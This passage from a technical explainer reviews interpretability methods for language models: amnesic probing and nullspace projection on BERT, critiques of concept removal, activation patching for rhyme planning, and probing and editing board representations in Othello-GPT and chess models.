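*Amnesic probing* intervenes by deleting the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse without that information. Their procedure has five steps.

1. They ran annotated text through BERT-base and collected the vectors from its last layer, each 768 numbers long.
2. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from these vectors.
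3. They removed the direction that the probe relied on. If a probe for a two-valued property has the weights *θ*, each vector *h* becomes *h* − (*θ*·*h* / ‖*θ*‖²)*θ*. With *θ* = (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A property with more labels has one set of weights for each label, and this step removes them all.
4. They trained a new probe on the changed vectors, since other directions might still reveal the property. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until the probe scored within one point of always choosing the most common label.
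5. They passed the changed vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words and measured how far its accuracy had fallen.

Steps 2 to 4 are called iterative nullspace projection. Removing any direction could lower BERT's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

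| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction: random removal | Word prediction: property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
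| Phrase starts | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Phrase ends | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase-boundary information did no damage, although a probe could predict the boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy. The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret, since removing 738 of the 768 directions at random did almost as much damage as removing the label information.

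Elazar and colleagues reported that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the damage done by removing the property (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in magnitude). This finding is fragile because it rests on six properties and because raw accuracy ignores how easy each property is to guess. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but it beats always guessing the most common label by only seven points. Ranking the properties by their gain over that baseline instead gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the damage. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a decodable property can go unused.

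Even that result depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its training, BERT predicted it with about 57% accuracy before any information was removed. Removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions. Removing information about coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for removing random directions.

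Removing coarse tags also led to the kind of errors one would expect if BERT used that information. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often replaced grammatical words with nouns and verbs, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, an automatic tagger labelled 200 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 after it. General damage to the vectors would not obviously produce this pattern.

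Removing a property did not always do the most harm at the layer where it was easiest to decode. When the word was hidden, removing coarse tags hurt word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but a probe could predict the tags accurately only towards the last layers.

### What else is lost

A random-direction control shows that the directions a probe finds are more important than most, but not that they encode only the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a linear probe can use other features even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages those other features.

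A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a representation has two numbers. The network's answer depends only on whether the first is positive or negative, and the property depends only on whether the second is. There are four inputs:

| Input | First number | Second number | First number after removal | Second number after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
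| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

A probe that uses only the second number predicts the property perfectly. So does a probe that adds the two numbers, since the sums are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Many training methods select the probe with the larger margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest input. The margin is 1 for the first probe and about 1.41 for the probe that adds, so these methods select the probe that adds. Its margin is larger because the first number has the same sign as the second in A and C, the two inputs closest to the first probe's boundary.

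The last two columns show the result of removing the second probe's direction, (1, 1). The network can no longer answer for A or C, although it never used the property. An amnesic probing experiment would lead researchers to conclude wrongly that it did. The removal also doesn't fully erase the property, because the second number still has the right sign for B and D. Another round of removal would delete the direction (1, −1) and leave only zeros.

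Kumar and colleagues tested the same effect on real networks. To get classifiers that did not use a given property, they trained each one on data in which that property was constant. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property. A fourth detected number words in artificial text, with sentence length as the property. They then applied iterative nullspace projection, using data in which the property was correlated with the correct answer to varying degrees.

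Accuracy on the artificial text eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every degree of correlation, even though removing the property should have made no difference to these classifiers. The contradiction detector's accuracy also fell to the level of guessing, except when the property and the answer were uncorrelated. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. The stronger the correlation, the sooner accuracy fell.

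Stopping early did not solve the problem, because the removal had already made the classifier depend more on sentence length, the property it was supposed to delete. Kumar and colleagues measured this on the artificial text, where they could change a sentence's length directly. When length and answer matched 80% of the time, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the stage where its accuracy began to drop. The shift had been smaller before the removal.

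They found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a probe cannot find the property in it. On three of the four datasets, the method did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the property compared with ordinary training.

The objection applies to Elazar and colleagues' experiment, because parts of speech are strongly correlated with the words BERT has to predict. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, since they are unlikely to line up with the correlated features. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its word-prediction layer. With the word hidden and coarse tags removed, this raised accuracy from 33.3% to 66.5%. They took such recoveries as evidence that the missing property explained the damage. But 66.5% is well above the 57.0% BERT scored before the removal, because BERT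 now received the correct tag of a word it could not see, and that new information could make up for other losses.

A fall in accuracy after removal is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses the property. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is stronger because the errors had the predicted pattern. Kumar and colleagues suggest first testing a removal method on a classifier known not to use the property, which the method should leave unchanged.

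### Predicting a particular change in the output

An intervention is more informative if the property determines which output should change and how. Agreement between subject and verb is a convenient case.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied a recurrent language model that often chose the wrong verb when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. Probes suggested that in these sentences the model had often stored the number badly as soon as it read the subject. They therefore paused the model after the subject and used the probes to correct its activations. If *E* is the probe's error in predicting the correct number, the correction is

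*h* → *h* − 0.5 · ∂*E*/∂*h*

The derivative shows how the error changes with each number in *h*, so the step moves *h* slightly towards the correct prediction. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. If it used the information the probe had found, it should choose the correct verb more often.

The correction raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsensical ones. In a sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the correction it scored "suggests" clearly higher, while its scores for the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result.

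The sample was small, with 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsensical variants of each, so the percentages correspond to a net gain of three ordinary sentences and 18 nonsensical ones. Giulianelli and colleagues pushed the activations only towards the correct grammatical number. It would have been useful to test whether pushing them towards the wrong number produced more wrong verbs.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) returned to deleting information but again made a precise prediction. They used amnesic probing to remove grammatical number from BERT-base, then tested whether it still preferred "goes" to "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". BERT needs the subject's number to choose correctly, so removing an encoding of number that it uses should make it less accurate.

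Lasri and colleagues found strong evidence that BERT relies on a linear encoding of grammatical number. They also found that it uses separate encodings for nouns and verbs. An ordinary probe would not have revealed these separate encodings, because one linear probe trained on both kinds of word could predict number almost perfectly. Their experiments indicate that number information passes from the noun to its verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

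Kumar and colleagues' objection has less force here because number determines the right verb form, whereas gender might only be correlated with the content of a tweet. The deleted directions could still encode something else that correlates with number, such as the meanings of nouns that are usually plural.

Tree structure allows similar predictions when a sentence has two possible trees. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) uses sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

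They took the vectors from one layer of BERT-large and a probe for syntax trees. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the vectors step by step until the probe's predictions fitted one of the two trees as closely as possible. They then passed the changed vectors through the remaining layers and compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs, and repeated this for the other tree. The probes included Hewitt and Manning's linear distance and depth probes, as well as non-linear versions with two or three layers.

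A second set of sentences had the form "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". If "the vet" is the object of "scratched", the gap needs a subject, such as "she". If "the vet" is the subject of "ran", an adverb such as "immediately" fits. Tucker and colleagues found that BERT's predictions of missing words appeared to depend on the tree-like information in its vectors.

They found no such dependence in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. One test sentence was "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by the question "Who had the telescope?" The answer should depend on whether "with the telescope" belongs to "saw" or to "the boy". The probes recovered syntax trees well from this model too, but changing the vectors to fit one tree or the other did not change its answers as expected.

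Ambiguous sentences suit this test because both trees are legitimate, so the intervention does not require the network to represent an impossible sentence. Both sets of changes also start from the same vectors, so a difference between their effects is hard to attribute to a general disturbance of the network. However, Agarwal and colleagues caution that the effects were not consistent across models or probes.

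### Rhymes at the end of a line

Activation patching changes a representation without using a probe. The researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared this method with probing as a test of whether language models prepare a rhyme before they write the line that contains it.

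Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A suitable second line might end in "night". They trained linear probes to predict the second line's final word from the vector at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. They tested more than ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

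In the largest models of all three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than one word later. In Gemma-3, the largest gap grew from 11 points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. But in ordinary text, probes for the word eight places ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. The probing results alone would suggest that large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

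Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet that needed a different rhyme. If the model relied on that vector, the second line should end with the other rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing it at layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the vector at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, but replacing the one at the last word of the first line did produce the other rhyme.

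Those two models therefore keep rhyme information at the line break but rely on the rhyme word. Ma and Rui note that attention might copy the rhyme to the line break without later computation using it there. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers, then lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work.

The difference between the models is large, but the main patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma's 63% runs from 48% to 78%.

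### When an intervention misleads

An intervention that has no effect may have missed part of the encoding. If a network stores grammatical number in two places and can use either, changing only one will leave the output unchanged.

For example, Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads in Gemma-3-27B that bring the rhyme to the line break. (Heads are parallel units within a layer that move information between words.) Patching any single head had no measurable effect, nor did patching the two or three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word. Patching the top five together produced the other rhyme in 46% of completions, almost three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Testing only single heads would have led to the conclusion that none of them mattered.

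Later layers can also restore what an intervention removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word left unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. They used iterative nullspace projection, which removes only what a linear probe can find, so the later layers could have rebuilt the tags from non-linear traces. If BERT performs just as well after such a removal, that does not show it can do without the property.

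The same caution applies to Tucker and colleagues' question-answering model, which may have encoded the sentence's structure in a form that their probes did not change. The evidence on Qwen3 and Llama-3 is better, because Ma and Rui patched both places where the rhyme was decodable. Patching the rhyme word alone changed the output's rhyme to match, but patching the line break alone did not.

A change in the output can also be misleading. Later layers have learned to process the vectors that earlier layers normally produce, so an intervention that produces unfamiliar vectors may change the output for reasons unrelated to the property. Removing 585 of 768 directions, as Elazar and colleagues did for fine part-of-speech tags, almost certainly produces such vectors. Removing the same number of random directions is only a rough control, because vectors vary more in some directions than in others,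 and removing equal numbers of directions can therefore move them by very different distances.

Activation patching reduces this risk because the network produced each vector that is inserted. The combination may still be unusual, since the surrounding vectors come from a different input. The best protection is to predict specifically how the output will change. A disturbed network might well fail to rhyme, but it is unlikely to produce the other couplet's rhyme by accident.

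## Can a probe read the board from a network that has seen only moves?

Disputes about syntax probes are hard to settle partly because nobody knows what a language model should contain if it has learned grammar. Board games are simpler because their rules are exact, a short program can work out the position after any list of moves, and researchers can generate as many games as they need. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves from Othello games, then used probes to look for the board position in its activations.

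### How a move changes the board

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of its own colour. All the enclosed discs then change colour.

The game begins with four discs in the centre. Suppose Black has D4 and E5, and White has D5 and E4. The first three moves might be as follows:

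| Move | Enclosed disc | Colour of D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Black plays C5 | D5, between C5 and E5 | Black |
| White plays C6 | D5, between C6 and E4 | White |
| Black plays D6 | D5, between D6 and D4 | Black |

After the Othello moves C5, C6, D6, the disc on D5 has changed colour three times, but D5 does not appear in the transcript. Working out its colour from the transcript requires knowing which discs each move enclosed, and that depends on all the earlier flips.

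### A network trained on transcripts

Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and representations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues started with random weights and trained the network only to predict the next move. Nothing in its input showed which squares are neighbours, which player made a move or which discs flipped.

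Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 games from human competitions. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on human games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check whether the network was recalling whole games, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, from the random training games. A network trained on the rest made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, and it cannot have memorised the games that were removed.

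### One probe per square

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict whether the square was black, white or empty. Each probe's input was the network's representation of the latest move. Each linear probe had one set of 512 weights for each of the three answers, and each MLP probe had one hidden layer. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers at four of the network's eight layers.

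| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | Human games | 24.2 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Linear | Random games | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| MLP | Untrained | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| MLP | Human games | 12.8 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| MLP | Random games | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. After *t* moves, 60 − *t* of the 64 squares are empty, which averages out at 47% over a full game. (Li and colleagues give 52.95% in their text, but a footnote gives the error as 47%, which is the share of correct answers.)

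At layer 7 of the network trained on random games, the MLP probes got about one square per board wrong, compared with about 17 on the untrained network. Linear probes did best at layer 3, where they got 20.4% of squares wrong, or about 13 per board.

The network trained on human games gave worse results, but it also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, so the results don't show that learning from strategic play produces a poorer representation of the board.

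Li and colleagues split the positions at random into training and test sets, so positions from the same game could end up in both. Consecutive positions share most of their discs, so a probe might benefit from training on near-duplicates of test positions. This cannot explain the main result, because the probes on the untrained network had the same advantage and still did badly.

### Did the probe work out the board by itself?

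The moves determine the board, so by the data-processing argument, any representation that preserves the moves contains all the information about the board, whether or not the network has computed it. Nanda's 2023 blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes the extreme case, in which a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves and calculate the board from scratch.

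The untrained network is a good test of this extreme case. Its representations also mix together the earlier moves, but the MLP probes could not recover the board from them. The probes are evidently too weak to compute the whole board from an arbitrary record of the moves.

The MLP probes might still do part of the work of computing the board. Training could give the network a tidier record of the moves, or of some simpler properties of the position, from which the probes could then compute the colours. The poor results of the linear probes made this a serious possibility, but Li and colleagues concluded instead that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

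According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was non-linear.

### My disc or yours

Nanda found a single unit in the network that responded on odd-numbered moves to a white disc on D1 together with a black one on E2, and on even-numbered moves to the reverse. This made sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn is next, rather than its colour.

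The disc on C5 in the opening above shows why this makes a linear probe fail. Suppose a number *m* in the representation is +1 if the disc on C5 belongs to the player who moves next, −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and 0 if C5 is empty.

| Position | Next to move | Disc on C5 | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Black plays C5 | White | Black | −1 |
| After White plays C6 | Black | Black | +1 |
| After Black plays D6 | White | Black | −1 |

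The disc stays black, but *m* changes sign with every move. For a white disc, the signs are reversed. A linear probe has to give *m* one fixed weight. If a positive *m* counts as evidence for black, the probe is right whenever Black moves next and wrong whenever White does. A negative weight makes it right only when White moves next. Over a whole game the two cases cancel out, so the best weight is close to zero.

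It doesn't help to give the linear probe a second number, *t*, which is +1 when Black moves next and −1 when White does. The colour is the product *m* × *t* (+1 for black and −1 for white), and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* can reproduce it. An MLP probe needs only two hidden values:

ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) − 1

Combining each square's ownership with whose turn it is gives +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' MLP probes had learned a calculation of this kind. If so, the probes did part of the computation, but only this simple step. The network had already done the hard part, tracking the flips.

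This account also roughly predicts how accurate a linear probe should be with black and white labels. If the probe identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc, it will be right for 47% of squares plus half of the other 53%, or about 73%. Li and colleagues' best linear probes scored 79.6%, and later replications scored about 75%. These scores may be higher than predicted because some squares hold one colour more often than the other at certain stages of the game.

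Nanda tested the idea by training one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move, so that *m* always had the same relation to colour within each set. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate, and the weights that separated black from white in one were nearly the negative of those in the other. With the colours swapped, the probe for Black's turns worked fairly well on White's turns, though less well in the corners. This first test left out the opening and closing moves, which made the task somewhat easier.

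In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" refers to the player about to move. A single linear probe could then read the board at every move. They tested it on 1,000 held-out games, using the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games.

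| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of the square at that move | Black, white, empty | 61.8 |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The linear probe was more accurate with the new labels than the MLP probe had been with the old ones. This largely answers the objection that the probe, rather than the network, computes the board, since a linear probe cannot follow a chain of flips by itself. Wattenberg, who had expected a non-linear representation, co-authored the new study.

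Mine and yours also suit the task because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A network that records ownership can therefore use one set of rules for both players. Nanda and colleagues found further signs of this in the network's attention heads, some of which attend only to every other move and so collect information from one player's moves at a time.

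They also found that linear probes could detect which discs the latest move had flipped. The F1 score, which combines the share of flipped discs found with the share of detections that were correct, rose from 75% at the lowest level they tested to 97%. This result is harder to explain as a by-product of recording the moves, because the transcript doesn't mention flips.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found linear representations of the board in Othello networks. In deeper networks, the representations generally became stronger in later layers.

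The weak point in Nanda and colleagues' study is its untrained control. They report that a linear probe on a randomly initialised network scored only 34% to 37%, about what random guessing among three labels would score. But a properly trained probe should do at least as well as always answering "empty", which would score 47%, and Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71% to 73% on their untrained network. Nanda and colleagues do not explain the difference. Li and colleagues' control is more credible, but they ran it only with "black" and "white" labels, so it does not show how well a linear probe can predict "mine" and "yours" from an untrained network.

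### Predicting the board without any flips

Garg also asks how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips, which gives a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. The maximum is 100% because the moves determine the board.

Garg computed three floors, each with all the information in the one before:

- The *position* floor uses only the number of moves so far and where the square is on the board.
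- The *recency* floor adds whether either player chose the square in the last four moves, which player it was, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- The *placement* floor adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago.

The placement floor describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. In the opening above, it would record Black's move on C5 but not the three flips on D5.

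Garg used Li and colleagues' published network and 1,000 new random games, taking eight positions from each. Garg put all positions from the same game in the same part of the data, which avoids the problem of near-duplicates. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Position floor | 62 | 62 |
| Recency floor | 66 | 66 |
| Placement floor | 80 | 81 |
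| Placement floor, linear classifier only | 76 | 80 |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 74.5 | 98.6 |
| MLP probe on Othello-GPT | 89.2 | 98.5 |

With black and white labels, the linear probe scores 74.5%, which is below the placement floor. That floor comes from a non-linear classifier, but even with a linear classifier it is 76%. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. With mine and yours as labels, the linear probe's score is 92% of the way from the placement floor to the ceiling.

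Garg attributes the linear probe's accuracy with black and white labels to disc placement. The comparison shows that placement would be enough to reach that score, but not that the probe relied on it. The sign flip better explains why the score is so low, since a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colours would do almost as well.

The MLP probe with black and white labels recovered only 45% of the range. Li and colleagues' MLP probes had reached 98.3% accuracy on the same network, which would be more than 90% of the range measured from Garg's placement floor. The gap is most likely due to Garg training the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. With the same number of positions, a linear probe for mine and yours reached 98.6%. The relative labels are therefore easier to predict with a simple probe and also need fewer examples. Voita and Titov's description length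 measures this kind of difference.

The placement floor is also a stricter baseline than the untrained network. Li and colleagues' MLP probes classified at most 74.6% of squares correctly on that network, and Garg's classifier did better from placement alone. A researcher who compared a probe only with the untrained network would underestimate how much of the board can be predicted without tracking flips.

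Even the placement floor, which uses the history of one square and its distance from the latest move, leaves out simple information about who played on the surrounding squares. A classifier given the placement history of all 64 squares might do better by learning, for example, that discs surrounded by the opponent's moves have usually flipped. But for this information to account for the linear probe's 98.6% accuracy, the classifier would have to remove nearly all of the remaining 19 percentage points of error without computing the flips.

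### Comparing networks without probes

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes because they were concerned that probes can exploit accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network arranges information as a whole. Instead, they asked whether different networks trained on Othello end up with similar representations.

Yuan and Søgaard used seven models: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. To compare two models, they gave both the same games and took the vector that each model's last layer computed at every move. They then looked for a linear map to turn one model's vectors into the other's.

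In the supervised version, they fitted the map to pairs of vectors from the same move of the same game, using 1,000 games. The unsupervised version used no such pairs. Instead, they trained a second network to distinguish the mapped vectors from the other model's real ones, while training the map to make them indistinguishable. They then refined the map using the vectors that matched best.

The score was the average cosine similarity between the mapped and real vectors, which is 100% when they point in the same direction. Across seven pairs of models trained on random games, it ranged from 74% to 93% with supervision and from 73% to 97% without. Yuan and Søgaard see this as considerably stronger evidence that the models have learned the board than the earlier probing studies provided.

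Their results do not support that conclusion. Two models may have similar representations because both encode the number of moves so far, the latest move or the set of legal next moves. Similarity in the last layer is especially weak evidence, because that layer directly produces the prediction and all the models learned to predict the same thing. Yuan and Søgaard report no comparison with untrained models, which would show how much similarity comes from giving two networks the same games.

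The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games rather than millions, and 24% to 38% of their predictions for random games were illegal moves. If high similarity showed that models had learned the board, we would expect them to predict legal moves more often.

Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Between Bart and Mistral, the cosine similarity was 79.1% with supervision and 97.2% without it, even though the supervised map had the correct pairs to learn from. Cosine similarity can be high because all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, so a high average does not necessarily mean that the map matches the right positions.

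Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' vectors for different squares. In their examples, the square most similar to the predicted move was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models learned something about the layout of the squares, but a model can learn which squares are neighbours without keeping track of the discs on them. Li and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they plotted the weights of their 64 probes. The points formed a rough grid for the trained networks. They also formed a grid for the untrained network, though a more jumbled one.

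### From Othello to chess

Work on chess prompted the Othello experiments. In *Learning Chess Blindfolded* (2021), Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess transcripts, and the models predicted legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers inferred from these predictions that the models tracked the board, but did not examine how the models represented it.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer to predict the next character in transcripts of real chess games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Linear probes could then recover the positions of the pieces from the network's representations. He also found that the network estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict moves in real games but can't be inferred from games of random moves.

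Chess is a harder classification problem than Othello, since each square has 13 possible states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). But the state of a chess board is easier to track. As Nanda points out, chess pieces do not change colour, and a model can often find a piece by looking up its most recent move. Probe accuracies in the two games are therefore not directly comparable.

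A simple baseline for chess could guess that each square holds the last piece that moved there, or its starting piece if none has. This rule would get many squares right without tracking the game, especially in the opening, but it would fail on squares that a piece has since left. Standard notation makes these squares hard to identify, because "Nf3" records that a knight moved to f3 but not where it came from. A probe's accuracy on vacated squares would therefore be better evidence that a network keeps track of the board than its average accuracy over all 64 squares.

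### Exact labels and a choice of encoding

Syntax probes depend on annotators' decisions, some of which linguists dispute. The contents of an Othello square are not open to that kind of dispute, so if a probe gets one wrong, the error may come from the probe or the network but not from the label. The highest possible accuracy is also known exactly for Othello, whereas no one can say how accurately an ideal reader could predict a treebank's trees.

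Even exact labels can be expressed in different ways, and the choice affects a probe's accuracy. A disc can be labeled by its color or by whether it belongs to the next player. Both labels are correct, and anyone who has the list of moves can convert one into the other. But a linear probe scores about 75% with color labels and over 99% with next-player labels. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Researchers chose color labels first because people see black and white discs on the board.

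Nanda and colleagues use gravity to illustrate the problem. Gravitational force depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose a network that calculates this force has a unit whose value is the squared distance. A researcher could describe the unit as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance. Hewitt and Manning faced the same choice when they matched squared distances between word vectors to distances in a syntax tree.

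Researchers have defined "mine" differently. Nanda and colleagues assigned it by whether the move number was odd or even, while Garg assigned it to the player who moves next. The two definitions agree as long as the players alternate, but a player with no legal move has to pass, and the labels are then opposite until the next pass.

A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence only against the encoding it tested. Success is weaker evidence if a researcher tried many encodings and reported the best one, since some may do well by chance or because the relabelling does part of the calculation. Neither is likely here, because Nanda got the idea of using "mine" and "yours" from the behaviour of a single unit before he trained the probes, and converting black and white into those labels requires only knowing whose turn it is.

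## Do the networks choose moves by means of that board?

A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT almost without error, but the network might still predict its next move some other way, such as directly from the list of moves. To test this, researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board and checked whether its predictions were legal on the edited board. These edits worked very well in Othello and less well in chess. Researchers disagree more about how the networks compute the board and whether representing it amounts to having a "world model".

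### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues gave the network the start of a game, picked a square, and adjusted the representation of the latest move until their MLP probe predicted a different disc on that square. They made this adjustment in small steps that lowered the probe's loss for the edited board, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had done to correct grammatical number.

Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also use the representations of earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the next layer reversed the edit to the disc on C4. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

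They tested 1,000 edited boards that could occur in a legal game and 1,000 that could not. If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. For example, if the board had eight legal moves and the network's top eight included seven of them, the score was two errors, one of each kind. For comparison, they scored the network's unedited predictions against the edited board.

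Nanda and colleagues used the same measure with a simpler edit. They added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square:

*x* → *x* + α*p*

Here *x* is the representation, *p* is the direction and α sets the size of the edit.

The table gives the average number of errors per position.

| Edit | With the edit | Without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li: change a disc's colour, possible boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
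| Li: change a disc's colour, impossible boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda: change a disc's owner | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda: erase a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Nanda: subtract the "just flipped" direction | 0.49 | 1.69 |

Every illegal move on the list replaces a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network's list was correct in at least 94% of cases.

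This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because editing the board would not change the network's predictions if the network did not use it. General damage to the representation would also probably not produce exactly the right list of moves.

The linear edit adds the same vector for a given square and owner in every game, but the moves that become legal depend on the surrounding discs. To get those moves right, the later layers must combine the edited square with the others. This rules out another explanation, that the vector simply raises the scores of certain moves without involving a board.

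Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which squares affect a prediction. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to predict good moves.

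However, the network may also have ways of choosing moves that don't use the board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the network's predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal predictions sometimes came at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

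They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The board still had an effect at that stage, since editing it in 1,000 positions after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

### Removing a chess piece

Nanda and colleagues' edits worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. This raised the question of whether networks form a usable board only after training on huge numbers of random games. Karvonen suspected that the human Othello dataset was too small. He trained his chess networks on 16 million human games, about 120 times as many as that dataset contained.

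In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2. He then subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the representation and sampled five moves. The table shows how many were legal on the original board and on a board without the piece.

| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
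| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
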